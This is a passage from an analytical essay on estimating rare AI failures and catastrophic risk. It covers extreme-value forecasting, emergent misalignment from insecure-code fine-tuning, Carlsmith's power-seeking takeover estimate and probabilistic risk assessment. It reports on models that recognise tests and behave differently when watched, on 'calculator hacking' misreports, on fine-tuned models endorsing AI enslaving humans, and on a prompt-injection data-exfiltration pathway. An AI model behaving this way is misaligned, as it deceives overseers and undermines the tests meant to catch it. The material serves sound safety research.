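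Jones and colleagues tested the method on misuse and misaligned actions. For misuse, they generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, and mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword. For misaligned actions, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the top ten that their method uses.

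| Forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the riskiest query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 20-fold | 320-fold |
| Misaligned actions: probability for the riskiest system prompt | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
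| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above a threshold | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

The extreme-value method is clearly better than the baseline, but analysts should not use its output as a point estimate in a risk model. For the riskiest misuse query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty ranges for future work, so analysts have to build a distribution from these past errors.

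That distribution should widen as the forecast extends further beyond the test data. Jones and colleagues say they tested their method on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation. Forecasting a billion uses from 1,000 queries would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. They expect the method to extend to such volumes because the extra distance looks short on a logarithmic plot, but that does not show that the line stays straight.

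### Later tests of the method

The method did worse when Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real prompts in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The prompts were messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

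Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three sources. Random variation in the top test scores affects every model and usually makes the forecast too high. The tail may also curve rather than follow a straight line, which can push the forecast either way. Deployment may also contain a rare kind of query that the test lacks, which makes the forecast too low. In an experiment where models had to keep a password secret, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. No curve fitted to the ordinary prompts could have shown how well the attacks worked. They therefore propose training the model itself until its failures become easier to extrapolate.

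Angell and colleagues avoided part of the extrapolation by making failures common enough to count. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With this technique, called importance sampling, they estimated probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They then used extreme value theory to forecast the risk from unseen queries, without relying on exact sentences or keywords as stand-ins for harm.

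In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Reichherzer and colleagues make failures more frequent by reversing the changes that safety training made to a model. With about 1,000 labelled answers, they estimated failure rates down to roughly 1 in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. But someone has to specify the failure in advance, and the altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. They warn that estimates become unstable or collapse when the altered model rarely produces some of the original's failures.

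### Real users and recognisable tests

All these forecasts assume that deployment queries resemble test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt. Even small differences can matter. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

OpenAI has tried to make the test queries more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and checked them after release. Forecasts from recent conversations were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average. But for GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming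 that each rate would match the previous model's. The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations was far below the actual rate of 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones. In 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in conventional alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% in real use.

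A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, though not always. Suppose, for illustration, that a model recognises 99% of tests and suppresses a behaviour whenever it does. If the behaviour never appears in 10,000 trials, only 100 of them provide evidence about real use, and the upper bound on its rate is 3% instead of 0.03%. Extreme-value forecasts have the same weakness, because the near misses they rely on would disappear along with the failures.

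### Emergent misalignment

The remaining assumption is that the model stays the same. Companies routinely fine-tune released models for particular jobs, and in February 2025 researchers reported that this can change a model's behaviour far beyond the job. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As intended, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

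The fine-tuned GPT-4o also changed in ways unrelated to code. The researchers asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another AI model to score the answers for harm and discard incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after the same kind of training, while weaker models barely showed the effect. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

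To narrow down the cause, the researchers also trained some models on secure code, some to comply with harmful requests, and some on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. None of these control models changed in this way. The researchers suggest that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content.

Training on data other than insecure code can also cause emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it after training on incorrect advice in fields including health, law and car maintenance, with slightly more misalignment from subtle errors than from obvious ones. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time on 168 prompts from outside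 those fields.

Mixing bad training data with good data can hide misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The models showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but showed more when they were told to format their answers like code.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Standard questions | With code-style formatting |
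|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | Below 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% misaligned |
| GPT-4.1 | The same mixture | Below 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |

More standard questions would have tightened the upper bound on the wrong quantity, since the failures depended on a cue that those questions lacked.

Researchers dispute how large and robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is brittle. Further training on good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but this turned out to depend largely on the length of the responses. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, cut misalignment by about half on average by changing only the format of the training data. A single rate is also a poor guide to what a model will do. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured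 eight kinds of bad behaviour across eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. These results are reasons to use a wide distribution over the rate in a risk model, rather than 20% from one experiment.

### Why the original model's tail gives no warning

Extreme-value forecasting extrapolates from few queries to many for a fixed model. The values of a and b describe only that model's tail. Fine-tuning produces a different model with its own tail, and the formula has no term for the new training data. Even a perfect forecast of how often the original GPT-4o misbehaves across a billion queries would not determine how often its fine-tuned version does.

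Misaligned answers were also common enough in the fine-tuned model for a small test to find them. At a misalignment rate of 20%, ten answers to the standard questions have an 89% chance of including at least one. A very small test of the fine-tuned model would therefore have been more useful than a very large test of the original.

Human judgement did not predict emergent misalignment either. Experts failed to do so in a pre-registered survey, according to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered it, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted it.

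Once the new training data are known, measurements of the original model can give some indication of how it will behave after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. But such measurements mainly show which prompts are likely to draw misaligned answers. They don't give the probability that a planned round of training will cause misalignment.

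### Putting the change into the estimate

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to forecast that probability from the training data. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure, such as deception. Leading AI models did poorly when asked directly, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every case where the failure increased ranks above every case where it did not. A more structured system scored 0.80. It uses an AI model to rate how strongly and how broadly the data encourage misbehaviour, then combines the ratings with past rates in a simple statistical formula.

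The system's probabilities had an average squared error of 0.134. The failure increased in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who gave 22% every time would have scored 0.172. The system's score is a useful improvement, but most of the uncertainty remains. The 22% rate would be a poor default for ordinary fine-tuning, because the researchers had planted bad examples in many of the datasets. They also measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect behaviour in open conversation.

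An analyst can use such a forecast by adding the alteration to the risk model as a separate event. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the tail forecast for an unaltered model is one failure per million uses. Fine-tuned versions account for 1% of all uses, 5% of those versions are broadly misaligned, and a misaligned version fails in 2% of its uses. The misaligned versions then add 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00001, or ten failures per million uses, which is ten times the forecast for the unaltered model. The failures would also cluster, because every user of a misaligned version would face the same higher risk.

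The 5% and 2% need to be expressed as distributions, which tests can narrow. The count of trials without a failure restarts from zero after each round of fine-tuning. If the new version then completes 300 trials without a failure, that bounds its failure rate at 1%, but only for the kinds of prompts tested. Dubiński and colleagues' results are therefore a reason to include some prompts that imitate the training data.

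These estimates require a list of failures to look for. Williams and colleagues also had an automated auditor search the replayed conversations for misbehaviour that nobody had listed. In a retrospective check, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. But calculator hacking was fairly common. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in ten million.

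## Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe, recalculated with distributions

Estimates of how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity rest on people's judgements about a chain of events, because no test can measure that risk and there are no past cases to count. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out a chain that other analysts have since reused.

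### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans and understand what they could do with more power over people.

| Premise, assuming that those above it are true | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
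| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. The loss of power destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

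Because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, Carlsmith can multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

The result is a point estimate of about 5% by 2070. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, such as one caused by a system somebody built out of curiosity, without a strong incentive.

He calls these numbers unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Low values for the premises gave him about 1%, and high values about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the report's six probabilities unchanged. Modest increases in the first five, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, roughly double the product, to 10.4%.

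### Random draws from a survey

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that the typical risk is much lower than a single product like this suggests. He wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, on how likely a catastrophe was once somebody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks. He therefore dropped Carlsmith's first premise and the 2070 deadline. Because the contest was about AI that escapes human control, he also added a question about whether people would refrain from deliberately ordering an AGI to do something catastrophic.

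Bates put the six questions to readers of a blog and two online forums where AI risk is a regular topic. Of the 42 who answered, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. Each respondent gave one probability per question, and Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%.

For each of the six questions, his simulation picks one person's answer at random. It multiplies the six answers to get the risk in one simulated world, and repeats this 5,000 times. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used the same method in 2018 to study why humans have found no alien civilisations.

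About 51% of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, so the median was a little under 3%. Roughly 5% had a risk of at least 50%. The mean was 9.65%. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, lower than both the median and the mean, because he used the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies all 5,000 odds together, takes the 5,000th root and converts the result back into a probability.

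Bates contrasts the 1.6% with the 18.7% he got by multiplying the typical answers to the six questions. Most of this more than tenfold drop comes from how he averaged, not from taking uncertainty into account. The typical answers were geometric means of odds, and answers close to certainty, such as 99.9%, pull such a mean up strongly. When a reader asked him to multiply the ordinary averages instead, he got 9.74%, close to the simulation's mean of 9.65%. Bates attributes the small difference to missing answers. So when both figures use ordinary averages, replacing the single numbers with distributions barely changes the mean.

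### Why the mean and the median separate

As the covariance formula implies, uncertainty about independent factors leaves the mean of their product unchanged, but it can change the median. According to Bates, one low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can make up for it because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of six probabilities is independently equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Each has a mean of 0.5, so the mean of their product is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. In the median case, three are high and three are low, so the product is 0.8³ × 0.2³, or 0.4%. Cases with at least five high values have a combined probability of 11% but contribute 66% of the mean.

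A decision about expected harm needs the mean probability. If the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, an insurer who set the premium by the median would charge $4.1 million and pay out $15.6 million on average. Using the geometric mean of odds would also set the premium too low. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord asked a different question, which was how likely it is that there are no other civilisations. The answer depends on how much of the distribution lies at the very low end, and wider uncertainty puts more of it there. The probability of a catastrophe, by contrast, is an average over possible worlds, so having more safe worlds lowers it only if the dangerous ones do not become dangerous enough to offset them.

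Bates's stronger point is that an average is a poor guide for someone who can find out more before acting. He gives the example of buying a house where the risk of fire is 50% a year if one bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if someone else did. Finding out who did the wiring is more useful than knowing that the average is 10%, because the owner of the dangerous house should rewire or sell, while the owner of the safe one needs to do very little. He therefore recommends research into whether our world is high-risk or low-risk, and this advice doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure.

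### Mixing different people's answers

Bates's distributions measure how much his respondents disagree, not how uncertain any of them is. Someone who answers 50% may be confident that the odds are even, or may think the premise is either nearly certain or nearly impossible without knowing which. Some respondents told Bates their views were too complex for one number. He acknowledges that his result describes what a particular community believes.

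The random draws also mix different people's answers. Suppose one person answers 20% to all six questions and another answers 80%. Their answers imply risks of 0.006% and 26%, so giving them equal weight puts the risk at 13%. Drawing each answer separately from the two of them recreates the earlier example, with a mean of 1.6%. Most of the simulated worlds then combine one person's answers to some questions with the other's answers to the rest, a view neither person holds.

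Readers of the essay pressed Bates on this, and he recalculated the survey with each person's answers kept together:

| How the six answers are combined | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn separately from different people | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Kept together for each person | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Accounting for the dependence between answers raises the mean, which matters for expected harm, by almost 80%. Bates judged the dependence too weak to overturn his conclusion, noting that his headline figure would rise by less than half. The mean rises because of the same covariance that made the three-step attack so much more likely than its averages suggested. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities account for one event making the next more likely, but they don't remove this covariance, because someone who is too optimistic about one premise is probably too optimistic about the others.

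The 1.6% figure also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. It rose to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

### Many stages and one structure

Carlsmith lists ways in which a long chain of premises can mislead. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may estimate the later ones as if they hadn't. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every extra premise lowers the product. Since the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, he treats his product as a lower bound.

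Some critics thought it far too low. One participant in an online discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* pointed out that 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about AI takeover, also called the number much too low in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

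Carlsmith replies that using fewer premises is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He doubts this proves much, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

The choice of structure matters even more when the inputs are distributions. Soares believes that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, so a model of his view would multiply the probabilities that safeguards succeed instead of the probabilities of the steps to disaster. If the six factors in the earlier example were safeguards, the median chance of survival would be 0.4% and the mean 1.6%. Greater uncertainty would then lower the median chance of survival, while in Bates's model it lowers the median chance of catastrophe. The mean does not change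 in either case.

Bates tried merging some of the questions, leaving four. This reduced the share of very safe worlds but barely changed his headline figure. Every version was still a chain of steps that must all happen and allowed for only one AGI, although containing one would not guarantee containing the next. Bates concedes in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that his results hold only under "quite specific structural assumptions". His simulation covers parameter uncertainty but not model uncertainty. Covering model uncertainty would require averaging over different kinds of chains.

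### An interval of three percentage points

A preprint posted in June 2026 also used distributions, and its estimate was far more precise. It put the probability that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

Its model has six threats, including AI systems that improve themselves, systems that deceive their developers, and malicious use. Each threat has a probability of arising, and two or three barriers that may fail. For self-improvement, the barriers are containment, limits on computing power, and techniques for keeping AI systems to their intended goals. The most likely values give

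0.15 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.016

The model adds the six products. A Monte Carlo simulation with 1,000 runs draws every input from a triangular distribution, which peaks at the most likely value and falls to zero at both ends of the input's range. The ranges are narrow. The probability of self-improvement is between 10% and 20%, and each barrier's failure rate stays within ten percentage points of its central value. According to the preprint's notes, the ranges for many of the barriers had to be inferred because no source gives them.

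Drawing the inputs independently narrows the result further, because a high value for one tends to cancel a low value for another. A single threat's contribution typically varies by about a fifth of its average, but the total varies by less than a tenth. Yet many of the inputs should be correlated, as in the NRC's example of the two pumps. The same alignment techniques guard against three of the threats, but the simulation draws their failure rate separately for each, as if they could turn out unusually weak against one threat and unusually strong against another.

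The inputs can be moved together without changing any of the preprint's ranges:

| What varies | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs, drawn independently (90% interval) | 11.3% | 14.4% |
| The six threat probabilities, moved together to the ends of their ranges | 8.2% | 17.9% |
| All inputs, moved together to the ends of their ranges | 4.3% | 30.1% |

The second row comes from the preprint's sensitivity test. The third row follows from the preprint's published inputs. It is an extreme case, not a 90% interval, but it better indicates how uncertain the model's estimate is.

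The preprint presents its narrow interval as a sign of consistency and contrasts it with an expert survey in which estimates ran from 10% to 80%. But every run of the simulation uses the same six threats, the same barriers and the same way of combining the threats. The interval therefore measures only how much the result varies if the structure and ranges are right and the inputs are independent. Bates's simulation also treats its inputs as independent, but its results run from near 0% to near 100%, spanning several orders of magnitude. In both simulations, the width of the result depends mostly on the input ranges.

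### Where a capability jump would enter

Carlsmith says he focuses less than some other writers on extremely rapid growth in capabilities, and he doesn't mention a jump in any of his premises, but a jump would affect several of them. It could make the first premise come true sooner, and it would leave researchers less time to solve the problem in the third. He doubts the fourth partly because he expects "warning shots", smaller failures that prompt people to act, and a jump could reduce their number. If capabilities rise slowly, he is especially reluctant to assume the fifth premise, that the damage grows into a complete loss of human power.

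Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a jump is 20% likely and changes only the third, fourth and fifth premises:

| | No jump | Jump | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 3 | 35% | 60% | 40% |
| Premise 4 | 60% | 85% | 65% |
| Premise 5 | 32.5% | 70% | 40% |
| Catastrophe (all six premises) | 3.4% | 17.6% | 6.2% |

The averages for the three premises match Carlsmith's figures, but the probability of catastrophe is 6.2% instead of 5.1%. Worlds with a jump account for more than half of that 6.2%. The difference is much smaller than in the three-step attack because a jump changes these probabilities by a factor of about two, not eight. As in that example, an expert who conditioned each premise perfectly on the earlier ones would avoid the error, in this case by answering 40%, 68% and 47%. Carlsmith worries that people find this adjustment hard to make.

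Bates's simulation has no variable for a capability jump, so a jump could appear only as a pattern in the answers. A respondent who expects one will probably give high answers to several questions, but the random draws then scatter those answers among different simulated worlds. A jump would most directly affect the question of whether an AGI that had begun to do serious damage would go on to disempower humanity. The typical answer was 57% among all respondents and 76% among the experts, by far the largest gap between the two groups. Bates also found this question one of the most useful for distinguishing high-risk worlds from low-risk ones.

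The preprint includes a jump, self-improving AI, but confines it to one of the six threats. Even if self-improvement were certain, the total would rise only to about 22%, because the other five threats and all the barriers would stay the same. A system that had improved that much would presumably also be better at deceiving the people who monitor it and at disabling its off-switch, but the model treats these as separate threats and draws their barriers separately.

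## Probabilistic risk assessment for AI and its bands of likelihood

To avoid false precision, Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors place each scenario in a broad band of likelihood, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", instead of giving an exact probability. Their framework adapts probabilistic risk assessment from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers calculate probabilities with event trees and fault trees.

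### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a break in a reactor's cooling-water pipe. According to NRC's *Event tree*, it then branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works or fails, until every branch ends in either a safe recovery or damage to the core. A fault tree works backward from the failure of one system to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The probabilities of these smaller failures roughly add if any one of them is enough to cause the system to fail, and multiply if all of them are necessary and they are independent.

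Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The emergency cooling has two pumps and a valve that both pumps need. Each pump fails 1% of the time, and the valve 0.1% of the time. Cooling fails if both pumps fail or the valve does, so the probability that it fails is about 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011. Multiplying by the frequency of pipe breaks gives about one core accident every 900,000 years. The shared valve causes most of these accidents.

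Analysts do this for every starting event and add up the likelihoods of the sequences that lead to the same outcome. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the uncertainty is fairly small for damage to the core, larger for the release of radioactive material, and largest for the effects on people outside the plant. An AI assessment also has to estimate effects on people, but the system it starts from is not as well understood as a reactor.

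### Causes missing from the tree

The calculation covers only the failures that someone has included in the model. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) acknowledges that even the thousands of accident sequences in a nuclear assessment reduce these omissions but do not eliminate them.

Actual risk can be several times the estimate based on known risks. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) report in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that just before the 1986 Challenger disaster, the risk of losing a Space Shuttle crew was about five times what a detailed assessment of the known risks would have given. They also counted three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate estimated in the Reactor Safety Study. Siu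 and colleagues caution that such worldwide rates treat all plants as interchangeable, although designs differ and safety has improved.

The importance of unknown risks varied between rocket programmes. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, developed in extreme haste, Benjamin and colleagues put the initial risk at about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas, built under less pressure, the ratio was about three. For Delta, which engineers based on an earlier rocket after replacing its unreliable parts, it was about one. This is a small sample, but it suggests that unknown causes matter most when a system is new and its developers are in a hurry, as with frontier AI.

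Everett and Dezfuli propose adding a branch for unknown causes to the fault tree. If known causes give a failure probability of P_K and experts believe the total is P_T, then, assuming independence, the unknown causes have a probability of

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

With a known risk of 10% and a total of 30%, the new branch gets 22%. The total has to come from experience with similar systems. Launch vehicles, for example, have rarely done better than one failure in 200 launches, so a claim of one in 5,000 for a new design would be suspect. AI catastrophes have no such record, so the size of the branch would be largely a guess.

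Wisakanto and colleagues add that a neural network does not divide neatly into parts with known failure rates, and that an AI system may itself discover new ways to fail. They compare such a system to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They still use the trees, but start from a broad catalogue of hazards instead of a list of components.

### An assessment from start to finish

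The framework comes as a spreadsheet. Assessors first record the system's version, safeguards and intended uses, and a time frame such as one or five years. They also decide whether to cover a single version or a whole product line, including versions that do not exist yet. This choice limits how large a capability jump the assessment can include.

They then work through the system's aspects, which fall into four categories: capabilities, specialist knowledge, affordances (the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act) and the parts of society or nature that it could harm. For each aspect, they look for harms that arise from what the system does well and from what it does badly.

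Next, assessors trace a pathway to harm. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions in the files an AI system consults. The system later retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker. Assessors can build the pathway forwards from the capability, as in an event tree, or backwards from the data breach, as in a fault tree.

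They give the outcome a harm severity level (HSL) from 1 to 6, defined by deaths, economic damage and other measures. They then estimate the probability of each step, given the earlier ones, and choose a likelihood level (LL) from 0 to 8 for the whole pathway. The spreadsheet converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9:

| Likelihood level | Probability | HSL-1 (1+ deaths) | HSL-2 (20+) | HSL-3 (700+) | HSL-4 (40,000+) | HSL-5 (3.5 million+) | HSL-6 (500 million+) |
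|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 1 in 10 to 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| LL-3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
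| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| LL-0 | Below 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The published bands don't cover probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1 trillion. Some of the everyday examples meant to calibrate assessors are also in the wrong band. Seven heads in a row illustrates LL-7, but its probability is 1 in 128, which belongs in LL-6. Three double sixes in a row illustrates LL-6, but its probability is about 1 in 47,000, which belongs two bands lower.

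For every pathway, assessors log their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, possible biases and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. Wisakanto and colleagues call this uncertainty tracing. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors would cite the figure as partial evidence for that step in the pathway and note the test conditions. A reviewer can see where an estimate is fragile, but the log describes the uncertainty in words, and the pathway still gets a single likelihood band.

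If a team does the assessment, its members estimate separately, then compare their reasoning wherever they differ widely. They need not agree, and the team keeps the highest estimate that survives the discussion. The Australian government's AI guidance, *Inherent risk assessment*, also tells assessors to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree. This protects against underestimation, but moving up one band at each of three steps would raise the result a thousandfold. The policy for nuclear assessments, according to Siu and colleagues, is instead to be as realistic as practicable, with no deliberate pessimism to make up for uncertainty.

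The final report card gives the highest risk level for each group of aspects and for the whole system. Taking the maximum stops minor scenarios from diluting a serious one, but it ignores how many serious ones there are. Thirty independent scenarios with a 0.5% chance each would all be in LL-6, yet the chance that at least one happens is 14%, which is in LL-8. A careful reader could notice this problem from a separate grid that counts the scenarios in each band, but nuclear analysts would have added the probabilities.

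### Bottleneck analysis and joint jumps

Assessors can account for a jump in capabilities through bottleneck analysis. They take one aspect of the system at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level, hold the others fixed and ask what new harms become possible. The spreadsheet includes nine-level scales for this. On the scale for how richly a system models the world, level 5 is reasoning about hypothetical situations and their long-term effects, and level 6 adds modelling what other intelligent agents believe and might do. An assessor who places today's system at level 5 might ask whether level 6 would let it manipulate its overseers.

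This puts the consequences of a jump on the list before anyone has observed one, which extrapolating from past scores would not do. But "plausible" has its everyday meaning here, with no number attached, unlike in the formal theory of belief and plausibility. A jump with a 1% chance and one with a 30% chance both count as plausible and produce the same scenario. The difference should affect which likelihood band assessors choose, since the probability that the capability exists is one of the factors, but bottleneck analysis doesn't help them estimate that probability.

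Holding the other aspects fixed also removes the common cause. In the three-step attack from the start, each step's success rate was 0.1 on trend and 0.8 after a jump. Suppose each step depends on a different capability:

| Capabilities that jump | Chance that the attack succeeds | Likelihood level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | Border of LL-5 and LL-6 |
| One | 0.8% | LL-6 |
| Two | 6.4% | LL-7 |
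| All three | 51.2% | LL-8 |

An assessor who raises one capability at a time gets 0.8% each time and misses the 51.2%. The more thorough versions of the assessment also check how pairs of aspects interact, which would give 6.4% if the assessor set both at their highest level. For combinations of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend collecting known and imagined threats, because there are too many combinations to check them all. In their example, strong reasoning, detailed cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access to a system together permit attacks that no two of them would. Assessors could cover a general jump without checking every combination by adding a single scenario in which all the capabilities reach their highest plausible levels together.

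### Multiplying bands

Each likelihood band from LL-1 to LL-8 covers a factor of ten, so every step in a pathway makes the possible range of the product ten times wider. An illustrative pathway with three steps gives the following:

| Step | Likelihood level | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dangerous capability exists | LL-8 | 10% | 100% |
| Someone misuses it, if it exists | LL-7 | 1% | 10% |
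| Serious harm follows, if misused | LL-7 | 1% | 10% |
| Whole pathway | LL-4 to LL-6 | 0.001% | 1% |

The result could be anywhere in a thousandfold range. For a harm at HSL-4 (at least 40,000 deaths), the risk level could be 4, 5 or 6. Longer chains widen the range. Carlsmith's six premises, with probabilities from 40% to 95%, all fall in LL-8, so an assessor who kept only the bands would know only that the product was between one in a million and 100%.

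The extremes are unlikely if the steps are independent. If each step's value is equally likely to be anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, the median for the pathway is about 0.03%. If the three values also vary independently, the 90% interval runs from 0.005% to 0.2%, and the average is 0.06%. If one cause moves them all together, the interval runs from 0.001% to 0.7%, and the average rises to 0.14%. The common cause therefore moves the average from LL-5 to LL-6, though each step stays in the same band.

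### What coarse bands gain and lose

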